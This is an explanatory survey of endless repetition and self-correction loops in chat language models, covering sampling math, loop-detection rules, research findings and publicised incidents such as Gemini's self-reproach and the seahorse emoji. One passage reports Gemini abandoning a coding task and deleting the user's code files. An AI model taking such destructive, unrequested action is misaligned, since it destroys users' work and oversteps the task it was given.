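# Endless repetition and self-correction loops in chat-tuned language models: known cases and proposed causes

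## How a chat model writes, and what counts as a loop

Endless repetition is a failure in which a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, repeats the same words until it reaches its output limit. In a related failure, the self-correction loop, the model keeps giving an answer, retracting it and trying another, without settling on one. The best-known public cases are chatbots' failed attempts to produce a seahorse emoji and Gemini's repeated statements of self-reproach. A looping model wastes computing time and usually leaves the user without an answer.

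Researchers have proposed six causes of loops: the procedure that picks each word, repetition in the training text, copying mechanisms inside the network, poor learning of difficult steps, gaps in the vocabulary, and the incentives of training. Judging between them requires knowing how these models produce text and how researchers decide that a text is a loop.

### One token at a time

A model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or, for rarer characters, a few bytes of a character. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, as the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* describes (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). *Generation with LLMs*, part of the documentation for a widely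 used Hugging Face software library, describes the same cycle.

The model's earlier words are part of its input at every step, and they influence the next token just as the user's words do. The model cannot erase anything it has written, so a mistake stays in the context, and the model can only address it by writing more.

What the network computes for each token is a raw score, the logit. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

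p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest logit, which is greedy decoding. ("Decoding" is the general name for picking tokens from the model's probabilities.)

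Suppose a model has just written "The total is 12." and only three tokens could come next: "So", "Wait", and the end token, which ends the answer.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 3.0 | 0.766 | 0.946 |
| "Wait" | 1.5 | 0.171 | 0.047 |
| end token | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 20.1, 4.5 and 1.6, and dividing each by their total of 26.2 gives the probabilities. Temperature 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which gives the most likely token a larger share of the probability.

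Most chat systems also trim the list of tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number k of the most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and temperature 1, "So" alone falls short of 0.9, but adding "Wait" brings the sum to 0.937. The decoder then draws between those two, with rescaled probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, and the end token is excluded. At temperature 0.5, "So" alone exceeds 0.9, so it is the only token the decoder can draw. The decoder is in a lock when, at every step, the only token left is the next token of a loop.

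The tests in *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) treat a temperature of 0.6, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 15, as typical of chat applications, 0.1 as cautious and 1.0 as adventurous. Lower temperatures make the model's next-token distribution more peaked, and higher ones make it flatter. Peaked distributions give repetitive text, while flat ones give incoherent text, according to the teaching material in *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024).

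A chat model ends its answer with an end token, which has a logit and competes for selection like any other token. If the decoder never draws it, the answer continues until it reaches a length limit, which is how looping answers usually end. A sample configuration in Hugging Face's *Text generation* sets both an identifier for the end token and a limit of 50 new tokens.

### What each stage of training adds

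In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text, including any pattern in it, but gives it no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers add that tendency through chat tuning. They first train the model to imitate good responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), then usually train it on people's preferences between answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. During chat tuning, the model also learns where an assistant's turn should end.

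A reasoning model is further trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a thinking mode in Google's family of downloadable models. The extra length helps on hard problems, but it also leaves far more room for a loop. In one set of tests in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues allowed reasoning models 30,000 tokens per response.

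Distillation trains a smaller student model on text from a larger teacher. Many small reasoning models learn to reason this way. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in Alibaba's Qwen3 family acquired their thinking mode through supervised fine-tuning and distillation from the flagship models. A student can pick up the style of its teacher's reasoning without acquiring the teacher's ability.

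Training stages vary by developer, and some developers now include one to counter loops. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model family, describes supervised fine-tuning, then a short anti-repetition stage, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Verbatim loops, list collapse and correction loops

In a verbatim loop, the model repeats the same sequence of tokens. A model asked about a delivery might write "The parcel left the depot on Monday. The parcel left the depot on Monday. The parcel left the depot on Monday." and keep repeating the sentence until it reaches the length limit.

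In list collapse, a model keeps numbering a list but repeats the same entry. Asked for French rivers, it might write "11. Loire, 12. Garonne, 13. Meuse, 14. Meuse, 15. Meuse" and keep repeating Meuse. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this a soft loop. When they asked the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested for the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly right, and the other 41 were all Volans.

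In a correction loop, a model keeps retracting what it has said and never settles on an answer, whether or not it repeats the same wording. Here is an invented example: "The capital moved in 1834. No, that was the port. It must be 1843. Wait, 1843 was the treaty. Let me start again: the capital moved in 1834." Lazaridis and colleagues observed the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 generate thousands of tokens in this way about the title of one episode of *The Wire*.

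A loop in which the wording varies can turn into a verbatim loop. Pipis and colleagues print a trace in which a small reasoning model, working on a competition problem about pairs of letters, keeps explaining in different words that each pair goes in alphabetical order. It breaks off, restates the problem several times, returns to the pairs, and ends up repeating a single sentence about them indefinitely. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by its internal state and found the same order of events, with sentences returning to the same few groups while their wording still differed. It is still useful to distinguish verbatim loops from correction loops, because a model in a correction loop may lack the answer, and "suppressing repetition cannot supply a missing fact," as Lazaridis and colleagues write.

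The most common term in the literature, "doom loop", is used for both verbatim loops and self-correction loops. In *Jais 3* and in Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), a doom loop is a verbatim loop, a span of text that repeats until the available space runs out. Lazaridis and colleagues define doom looping as self-correction that fails to converge, but they include runs that end up repeating a phrase, and they also use "doom-loop prompt" for a question that reliably sets off verbatim loops. We therefore can't infer from a lower "doom-loop rate" by Liquid AI's count whether correction loops also became less common.

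### Repetition that belongs in the text

Repetition is normal in songs with refrains, tables with repeated labels, and programs that use the same command on many lines. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for suppressing loops, and includes prompts that call for refrains, recurring names, structured formatting or exact copying to check whether the method damages legitimate repetition. Ordinary speech also repeats. The labelling instructions in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) count "I I I just couldn't remember" as natural hesitation, but a Cinderella story that keeps returning to the heroine's poverty and her cruel father as a degenerate loop.

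Software that cannot make this distinction cuts off good answers. The code editor Cursor stops a model when it detects looping. In a forum post, *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user described asking for an internet address in binary. The correct answer contains a run of 80 or more zeros, and Cursor stopped the model partway through them. A support reply acknowledged the mistake.

### Counting loops

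Reported loop rates depend on how each study defines a loop, and the definitions differ considerably. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if it contains the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times, or 10 times for models without reasoning training, whose answers are shorter. Lazaridis and colleagues check only the end of the output for a unit of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. They add a second rule for list collapse, which requires four consecutive lines that are identical apart from their numbering. Liquid AI requires a section that "repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters", which could mean 60 characters in one unit or in the whole stretch.

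Applied to the same invented endings, these rules give different verdicts:

| End of the output | Pipis and colleagues | Lazaridis and colleagues | Liquid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel sentence, ten times | missed | caught | caught |
| A 60-token block of several lines, thirty times | caught | missed | caught |
| "Meuse" on twenty numbered lines | missed | caught | missed |
| Corrections that keep changing their wording | missed | missed | missed |

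The parcel sentence is about eight tokens long. Ten copies make 80 tokens, in which any given 30-token sequence occurs at most seven times. The sentence would have to appear 23 times to count as a loop under the rule of Pipis and colleagues.

They made the rule this strict to avoid false alarms. When they relaxed it to a 10-token sequence appearing 10 times, the share of responses counted as looping from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had caught, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression. The choice of rule can also change which of two models appears to loop more. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small distilled model, loops less often than the much larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B under the strict rule (30% against 37%) but more often under the loose one (84% against 64%). Smaller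 adjustments to the strict rule changed little.

A threshold can also come from the task. Duan and colleagues gave models long calculations, none of which needed more than 500 digits, so they count a repeating run of digits as a loop only when it passes 500 tokens. Cursor's zeros would not count as a loop under that rule. Weidmann and colleagues measure the share of steps at which the new token extends a copy, at least four tokens long, of earlier text, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. That share was 12.4% across three small chat models with no loop control. This measure includes mild repetition that the other rules ignore, but it also counts a correctly repeated refrain.

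Rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the decoding settings differ. Pipis and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of responses to problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, while Duan and colleagues found a rate of about 7%. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding. Duan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. They also used a different rule for identifying loops and tested fewer problems.

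Lazaridis and colleagues compared the rules with human judgement by having reviewers label 81 outputs without seeing any detector's results. The first two judgements differed on 12 outputs, so people don't always agree on what counts as repetitive either. In the final labels, 44 outputs were repetitive. The paper's own rules caught 36 of those and raised five false alarms. Liquid AI's rule caught 26 and raised one false alarm, and most of the outputs it missed were list collapses. Yet on 400 outputs from another model, Qwen3.5-4B, Liquid AI's rule counted 181 loops and the paper's own rules only 74. Nobody labelled those outputs by hand, so it is unclear which count is more accurate.

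Correction loops are harder to detect than verbatim loops because a model that rephrases every retraction leaves no repeated string to search for. Lazaridis and colleagues ran the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on three troublesome list questions, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and 34 of 48 runs did not finish. Half of the 34 ended in verbatim loops. In the other half, the model was still correcting itself when it reached the limit, and neither of the paper's detection rules caught this. The only sign of such a loop is that the output reached its length limit, but this also happens to sound answers that need more room, and a run cut off at 8,000 tokens might have settled by 9,000.

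## Documented loops in chatbots that people use

Most of what the public knows about looping chatbots comes from screenshots. People post the strangest output they get, reporters quote it, and the companies seldom publish how often loops happen or why. These accounts are therefore good evidence of what loops look like but not of how common they are.

### Gemini's self-reproach

On 23 June 2025, the engineer Duncan Haldane posted screenshots of Google's Gemini abandoning a coding task. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes the output, which begins "I quit" and states that Gemini is deleting the whole project and that the user should find a more competent assistant. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* reports that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. This wasn't a loop, because the model stopped.

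In July, a Reddit user called Level-Impossible13 was writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and left Gemini to debug it in the Cursor editor. Gemini repeatedly changed the code, ran a test, and got the result back as new text in its context. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the log the user found on returning. Early on, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic" about its latest rewrite. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error. After four more attempts it wrote "this is the moment of truth" and, immediately afterwards, "I am defeated". Its comments, which included "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man", grew steadily darker over more than 20 further attempts.

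In the final message, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe, all universes, all possible and impossible universes, and so on up to everything and nothing. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, without saying to what.

Within a single session, the chatbot went from a correction loop to sentences that differed only at the end, and then to a verbatim loop. Pipis and colleagues saw a similar progression in the small reasoning model working on pairs of letters. The 86 copies, at about five tokens each, total about 430 tokens, which would count as a loop even under their strict rule. PC Gamer does not report what ended the run.

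Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) names a third user, TatoPennato, who had asked Gemini to merge some old files. Gemini produced a similar stream of insults directed at itself. Much of the other coverage is based on the first two posts, so the number of articles is a poor measure of the number of incidents. Some details also changed as the story was repeated. New York Post's *Google Gemini Glitch Makes chatbot Call Itself a Failure* (2025) says the July user wanted help building a new computer, not a compiler.

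Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, responded on 7 August, after an account on X had shared the June and July posts together. He wrote that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug we are working to fix" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day", but he gave no cause. His description fits the end of the July log but not Haldane's session, in which Gemini quit. Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix* (2025) reports that Google did not answer a request for comment.

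Only one public figure exists for how often this happened. Digital Watch's *Google works to curb Gemini’s endless self-criticism*, citing Ars Technica, says that the problem affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had already released updates to address it. This figure is only an upper limit, and it's unclear what counted as affected, which could range from one harsh sentence to a run that never ended, so we can't compare it with the loop rates that researchers measure.

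Anthropic has been more specific about a related problem, apparent distress in its own model. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the safety report published with the model, describes an automated screen of 250,000 conversations from early testing with real users. It found signs of apparent distress in 1,382 of them, or 0.55%. Repeated requests for harmful content were the most common trigger, and failure at technical tasks was another. Many of these conversations may have contained no loop, since the screen was designed to find expressions of distress.

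A later controlled experiment tested whether Google's models were unusual. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer with replies such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Each conversation lasted three to eight turns. Another model scored 4,000 responses from each for frustration on a scale from 0 to 10.

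In the eight-turn conversations, over 70% of runs from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 5 or more, compared with below 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiralled into self-criticism, but its text stayed coherent, while Gemma's sometimes broke down. Screenshots alone could not have shown the difference between model families, since other companies' models might have failed the same way without anyone posting it. Soligo and colleagues trace this difference to chat tuning.

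The scores measure emotional language, not repetition, but the two can occur together. In one of the responses with the most extreme scores, Gemma writes that it is breaking down, prints a string of sad faces, and then repeats "+ 100" over and over in a verbatim loop.

In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4 in 2026 and found that its frustration still rose from turn to turn but stayed far below Gemma 3's. When they rewrote the model's earlier replies to sound frustrated, Gemma 3 continued in that tone, while Gemma 4 returned to a calmer one. They could not explain the change. It did not eliminate loops, since Lazaridis and colleagues found both verbatim and correction loops in Gemma 4.

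### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse emoji. Many people remember one anyway, and a proposal to add it failed in 2018, as the blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* notes. Chatbots often claim that the emoji exists and try to print it, but print something else.

The earliest known report of the seahorse emoji failure is from 8 October 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*. A user on X posted a confused ChatGPT answer, which got eight likes in a year. On 6 September 2025 another user posted a similar answer and got more than 16,000 likes in a month. A week later the same user posted a Gemini answer containing the line "I am a prison for emojis", and a Reddit copy of the screenshot got over 18,000 upvotes. The failure was first reported eleven months before it became widely known, so its popularity is little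 evidence of when it began or how often it occurred.

SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a small test from September 2025, includes a short example from Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Asked whether there is a seahorse emoji, Kimi K2 answered yes and printed a unicorn. It corrected itself ("that's a unicorn"), said it would print the actual emoji, and printed a horse. It corrected itself again, wrote "Here it is", and printed the same horse. It then wrote "Still not right", said it would print the real one, and printed the horse a third time. After that, it wrote that no official seahorse emoji exists.

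Each of those retractions was correct. What survived them, until the last line, was the claim that a right emoji was there to find.

In another run of the same test, gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released for download, did not recover. The text reads like a chain of thought. It begins with a shell and then proposes the dolphin more than 25 times, often adding that this is a dolphin. The model writes "I'm repeating" three times and "I'm stuck" twice. It proposes another dolphin after each of the first four remarks, and the published text ends just after the fifth.

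Journalists got similar results from other models. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* collects answers from GPT-5 and reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, from heise online, describes a GPT-5 run that eventually recovered.

| Model | Reported by | Emoji on the way | Where the answer ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | heise online | several wrong ones | no such emoji |
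| GPT-5 | Tangermann | dozens of wrong ones | a wrong emoji |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Tangermann | unicorn, wave | the emoji exists |
| Kimi K2 | SeahorseBench | unicorn, horse three times | no such emoji |
| gpt-oss-20b | SeahorseBench | shell, then dolphin throughout | still looping |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SeahorseBench | one wrong one | the emoji exists |
| Google's AI Mode | Tangermann | none | no such emoji |

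A model can mislead a user about the seahorse emoji without looping. Qwen2.5 7B printed one wrong symbol, described it as a seahorse and stopped. Claude Sonnet 4 made two attempts, apologised for not displaying emoji reliably, and ended by insisting that the emoji was in the Unicode standard.

A single run is a weak basis for ranking models because the same question can get a different answer the next time. SeahorseBench made 60 calls to its six models, but its headline score measures how strongly a model asserts that the emoji exists. The setting also matters. Google's AI Mode, which runs on Gemini, answered Tangermann correctly within days or weeks of Gemini's "prison for emojis" answer on a chat server. The correct answer that heise online got from Gemini mentioned the discussions on TikTok and Reddit, so the question's fame may have helped Gemini answer correctly.

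A user on OpenAI's developer forum also reported answers that contradict themselves without stopping, in a post titled *Hallucinations and mind-blowing*.

By about March 2026, several leading models correctly answered that there is no seahorse emoji, at least when asked to vote yes or no. In Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji?*, a session on an AI vendor's website, six models had to vote and give reasons. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all voted no. Kimi K2.5, a successor to the model that had recovered in September, voted yes and gave the code number for the bison emoji.

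Kimi K2.5 was just as firm in a second session, Opper's *Is there such thing as a seahorse emoji?*. This time it gave the code number of the seal emoji. When the other models pointed this out, Kimi K2.5 repeated the number, printed the seal and dismissed their agreement as less authoritative than the Unicode standard. But Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* session ended with all six models voting no.

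These sessions show that most of the models had the fact right, but not that the loop is gone, because a model that has to pick an option and defend it never has to produce the emoji at the point where the older answers went wrong. Kimi K2.5 is a partial exception. It printed a seal emoji and did not correct it, which avoided the loop but left the user worse informed than Kimi K2's answer with three horses did.

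### Gemini 3 and loops made of actions

Unlike a chatbot answering one question, an agent (a model that carries out a task by running commands and reading the results) can get stuck repeating a series of steps. Each step may be short and end properly, so a limit on the length of a single answer won't stop the loop, and the user may be paying for every repetition.

Users reported loops in *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The first user encountered one while using the planning feature with Gemini 3 Flash and asked whether it would use up the account's quota. Another, who worked in Google's coding tool Antigravity for eight hours a day, reported "mad loops" that had started the day before. Neither starting a new chat nor switching from Flash to two settings of Gemini 3 Pro helped.

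A reply written in Google's voice called the problem a "tool execution loop" and said that Gemini 3 could hit an unexpected error and try too hard to fix it unaided, often because the request left unclear what counted as success. It advised stopping the agent immediately, then asking it to try the fix once and report the error if that failed. One user objected that this did not match their case. They said they had asked for a report on three bugs, with explicit instructions not to fix anything, and the conversation had run without problems until the loop began. A later reply said that Google had passed the matter to its internal teams.

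Users in the thread described several kinds of failure. One developer, who was calling Gemini 3 Flash from a program, got "end.end.end." until the tokens ran out. This verbatim loop involved no tools. The developer blamed a setting that forces the output into a fixed data format, and reported that describing the format in the prompt instead had solved the problem. The explanation is plausible because the developer tested a fix, but it covers only one program. Other users found that the agent kept stopping for no reason and had to be told to continue. People in the thread also wrote that Claude models did not loop like this, based on their own experience rather than a systematic comparison.

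In December 2025, the forum user MeltyMap asked Gemini 3 Pro for 200 unrelated random words, without explanations, and posted the results as *Entropy Collapse, Infinite Loops & Counting Failures in Long-Context Generation*. In just under 50 further tests, Chinese prompts quickly produced two endless loops. Japanese prompts produced runs of very similar words but no endless loop. English prompts mostly produced stable output, though one run entered a loop and got out again, and another froze the browser.

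Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to stop before reaching 200 words, while GPT-5.1 numbered its list and reached exactly 200. These observations are useful because others can try the same prompt. The explanations in the post are much less reliable because Gemini wrote them. It got the names of all three models wrong, and MeltyMap had to correct them. When another forum member tried the prompt on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model returned 200 entries with some repetition but no loop.

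Complaints about Gemini continued in 2026, but not all of them concern loops. In *The 2026 Stability Crisis*, another thread on the same forum, users complain mainly of general unreliability. To a waiting user, a model that hangs without producing text looks much like one that is looping, and nobody can tell the two apart without the output.

### Two Claudes in conversation

In some experiments, the text becomes repetitive even though no task has gone wrong. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". The copies exchanged greetings, moved on to philosophy, usually about their own consciousness, and then thanked each other at length. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages of empty space. Anthropic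 called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not trained the model to do it. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that essentially every conversation followed the same course.

Word counts for 200 of these conversations show how narrow the vocabulary became. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of 96 times each, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Exact repetition on a large scale was much rarer. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, which Anthropic noted was not a typo. The average was 15 per conversation, or about 3,000 in total, so about nine-tenths of the spirals came from that one conversation.

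This is a borderline case because the models repeated themes and phrases but usually not one fixed sequence of tokens, and they weren't retracting anything. Each message also ended normally, and the experimental set-up then prompted another. When Anthropic let the models end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, once the philosophy and thanks were over but before the spiritual stage.

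Claude Opus 4 also reached the same state without an open-ended prompt. In automated tests where another model tried to draw out harmful behaviour, this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One of those conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's more recent results, covers later Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns each per model. Claude Opus 4.1 still ended in bliss in 32% of its conversations, but that ending was absent from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most often dwindled to exchanges of single emoji, in 66% and 57% of conversations respectively. Claude Mythos Preview stayed coherent, and in 55% of its conversations the two copies repeatedly discussed why they could not end the conversation.

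## Decoding as the cause: how choosing likely tokens removes the way out

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so a model in a loop always has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of writing something else at the next step. On the decoding account of loops, the procedure that picks the tokens removes that chance. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling both discard less likely tokens. In a lock, where only the loop's next token is left at every step, the loop can't end.

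### The most probable text is repetitive

The evidence goes back to OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave a version with 762 million parameters the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoders. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

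| Decoder | Repetitive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Full distribution | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| (Human text) | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so predictable text has low perplexity.

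All the machine-written rows come from the same network, so changing the decoder alone moves the repetition rate from 0.2% to 74%. This is the best evidence for the decoding account. The perplexity column suggests a reason. Human text is far less predictable than greedy text, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. Always choosing the most likely token produces text that people hardly ever write, much of it repetitive.

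Sampling from the full distribution did well on repetition but produced incoherent text, such as a news story about unicorns that turned into one about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together probable enough that the decoder picks one fairly often. They proposed top-p sampling to cut off this tail. Unlike top-k, it allows many candidates when probability is spread across many tokens and few when it is concentrated. They also warned that setting p too low makes sampling behave like greedy decoding.

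Later theory supports cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the decoder draws has some probability in real language. But this guarantee doesn't prevent the decoder from also discarding good tokens, which in a loop are the ones that would end it.

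A decoder that discards unlikely tokens can discard the end token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) considers models whose end token always has at least some small fixed probability, ξ. If a program draws from the full distribution of such a model, the chance that it is still writing after t steps is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks towards zero, so every answer ends. The paper then constructs a model of this kind that ranks the end token last at every step. Any decoder that drops even the single least likely token will never draw this model's end token, so the output will never end.

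That model is contrived, but Welleck and colleagues found the same problem in trained ones. They trained a small GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text, and 37.9% of its greedy completions had not ended after 500 tokens. In two designs of an older kind of network, about 12% and 1.5% of greedy completions had not ended after 1,500 tokens, while every fully sampled completion had. If the decoder always keeps the end token as a candidate, the text is guaranteed to end eventually, though it can still repeat until then.

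### Each copy makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues had also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, which they called self-reinforcement. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it single sentences repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" in "I love oranges. I love oranges." with that of the first.

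The experiment used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, each repeated several times. After a single repetition, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities rose further with more copies, then levelled off. Even the random strings showed the effect, so it does not depend on the sentence making sense.

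With repetition, sentences that were probable to begin with rose in probability faster and levelled off higher. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which links self-reinforcement to decoding. Xu and colleagues suggest that random sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves less, and because it sometimes departs from a sentence that has begun to repeat. In continuations from their own model, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates under greedy decoding, against 1.4% under top-p 0.9 and 1.1% in human text.

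*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) gives the same diagnosis for a commercial system. Greedy decoding follows a single path, choosing the most likely token at each step, so once self-reinforcement has made the repeated wording the most likely, the model keeps repeating it until it reaches the token limit.

### How long a loop survives

Self-reinforcement makes a loop likely to continue, but not certain to. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) work out when continuation becomes certain. They start with a text that already contains several copies of a unit, such as a sentence, and calculate the chance that the copying continues.

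The calculation is simple because a verbatim loop is predictable. For as long as it continues, everyone knows what the next tokens will be, so the context at each step is known too, and the decoder's probability of picking the loop's next token is a fixed number. Call these numbers s_1 to s_L for the L tokens of the unit. The chance of one more complete copy is their product:

Q = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_L

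The chance of m more copies is the product of the Q values for those copies. To find these values without waiting for a model to start looping, researchers can write out the repeated text themselves, run it through the model once, and read off the probabilities. This technique is called teacher forcing.

Suppose the repeating unit has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95. If the decoder draws from the full distribution (pure sampling), the probability of one more copy is 0.95^5, or 0.77, and the probability of ten more is 0.95^50, or 0.08, so the loop will probably end before then. Under top-p 0.9, each of the five tokens reaches the cut-off by itself, so the decoder discards all the alternatives and the loop is certain to continue.

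The model can still leave the loop if just one of the loop's tokens is less likely. Suppose the model gives one of the five tokens a probability of 0.85 and the runner-up 0.06. Top-p 0.9 then keeps both, and renormalizing raises the loop token's probability to 0.85/0.91, or about 0.93.

| Unit | Decoder | One more copy | Ten more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens at 0.95 | pure sampling | 0.77 | 0.08 |
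| Five tokens at 0.95 | top-p 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.85 | pure sampling | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.85 | top-p 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Pure sampling can never lock, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1. If the chance of another copy never rises above some value Q below 1, the expected number of further copies is at most Q/(1 − Q), which is about 3.4 for the first unit in the table. But in real models, self-reinforcement raises Q. If the chance of leaving shrank fast enough with each copy, a loop could in principle last forever without being locked.

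Chen and Wang measured the chance that a model leaves the loop during one copy of the repeated text. After 200 repetitions, the median chance ranged from about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B.

### When top-p removes the last alternative

With a cut-off p above 0.5, top-p sampling leaves the loop's next token as the only possible choice if and only if the model's probability for that token, before truncation, is at least p.

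The proof uses only the top-p rule, which keeps a token if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than p. If the loop token's probability q is at least p, and so more than half of the total, the loop token must rank first. The tokens ranked above any other token then have a total probability of at least p, so the decoder discards all the other tokens. If q is below p, at least one other token survives. If another token ranks first, top-p keeps it because nothing ranks above it. If the loop token ranks first, top-p keeps the second-ranked token because the only probability above it is q, which is less than p.

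Without the condition that p exceeds 0.5, the loop token might not rank first. For example, if p is 0.4, the loop token has a probability of 0.45 and a rival has 0.5, top-p would keep only the rival, and the loop would end.

Greedy decoding locks into a loop much more easily than sampling does, because the loop token only has to be the most probable one, even if its probability is just 0.3. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, so it locks when every other token falls below that threshold.

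Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, had already suspected that top-p cuts too much when a model is confident. After the word "Donald", for example, a large GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p 0.95 excluded every other next word. To test whether this prolongs repetition, they took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. The prompt about Jay-Z, for instance, ended with "and media proprietor" six times in a row.

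GPT-2 Large continued to repeat in 47% of completions under top-p, compared with 23% under a rule that keeps every token above a small fixed probability and 26% under one whose threshold also depends on how uncertain the model is. Top-p led to more repetition than either rule at all four model sizes. Every decoder started from the same repetition, so the differences concern how loops persist, not how they begin. However, Hewitt and colleagues identified repetition by how predictable the text was, so they may have counted some completions that were predictable but not repetitive.

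Chen and Wang ran a larger test on eleven chat-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They repeated Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese, and hand-written lines of dialogue, list items and code, up to 200 times. They calculated what each decoder would do at every position and checked 150 units per model for a lock that held through the last ten copies.

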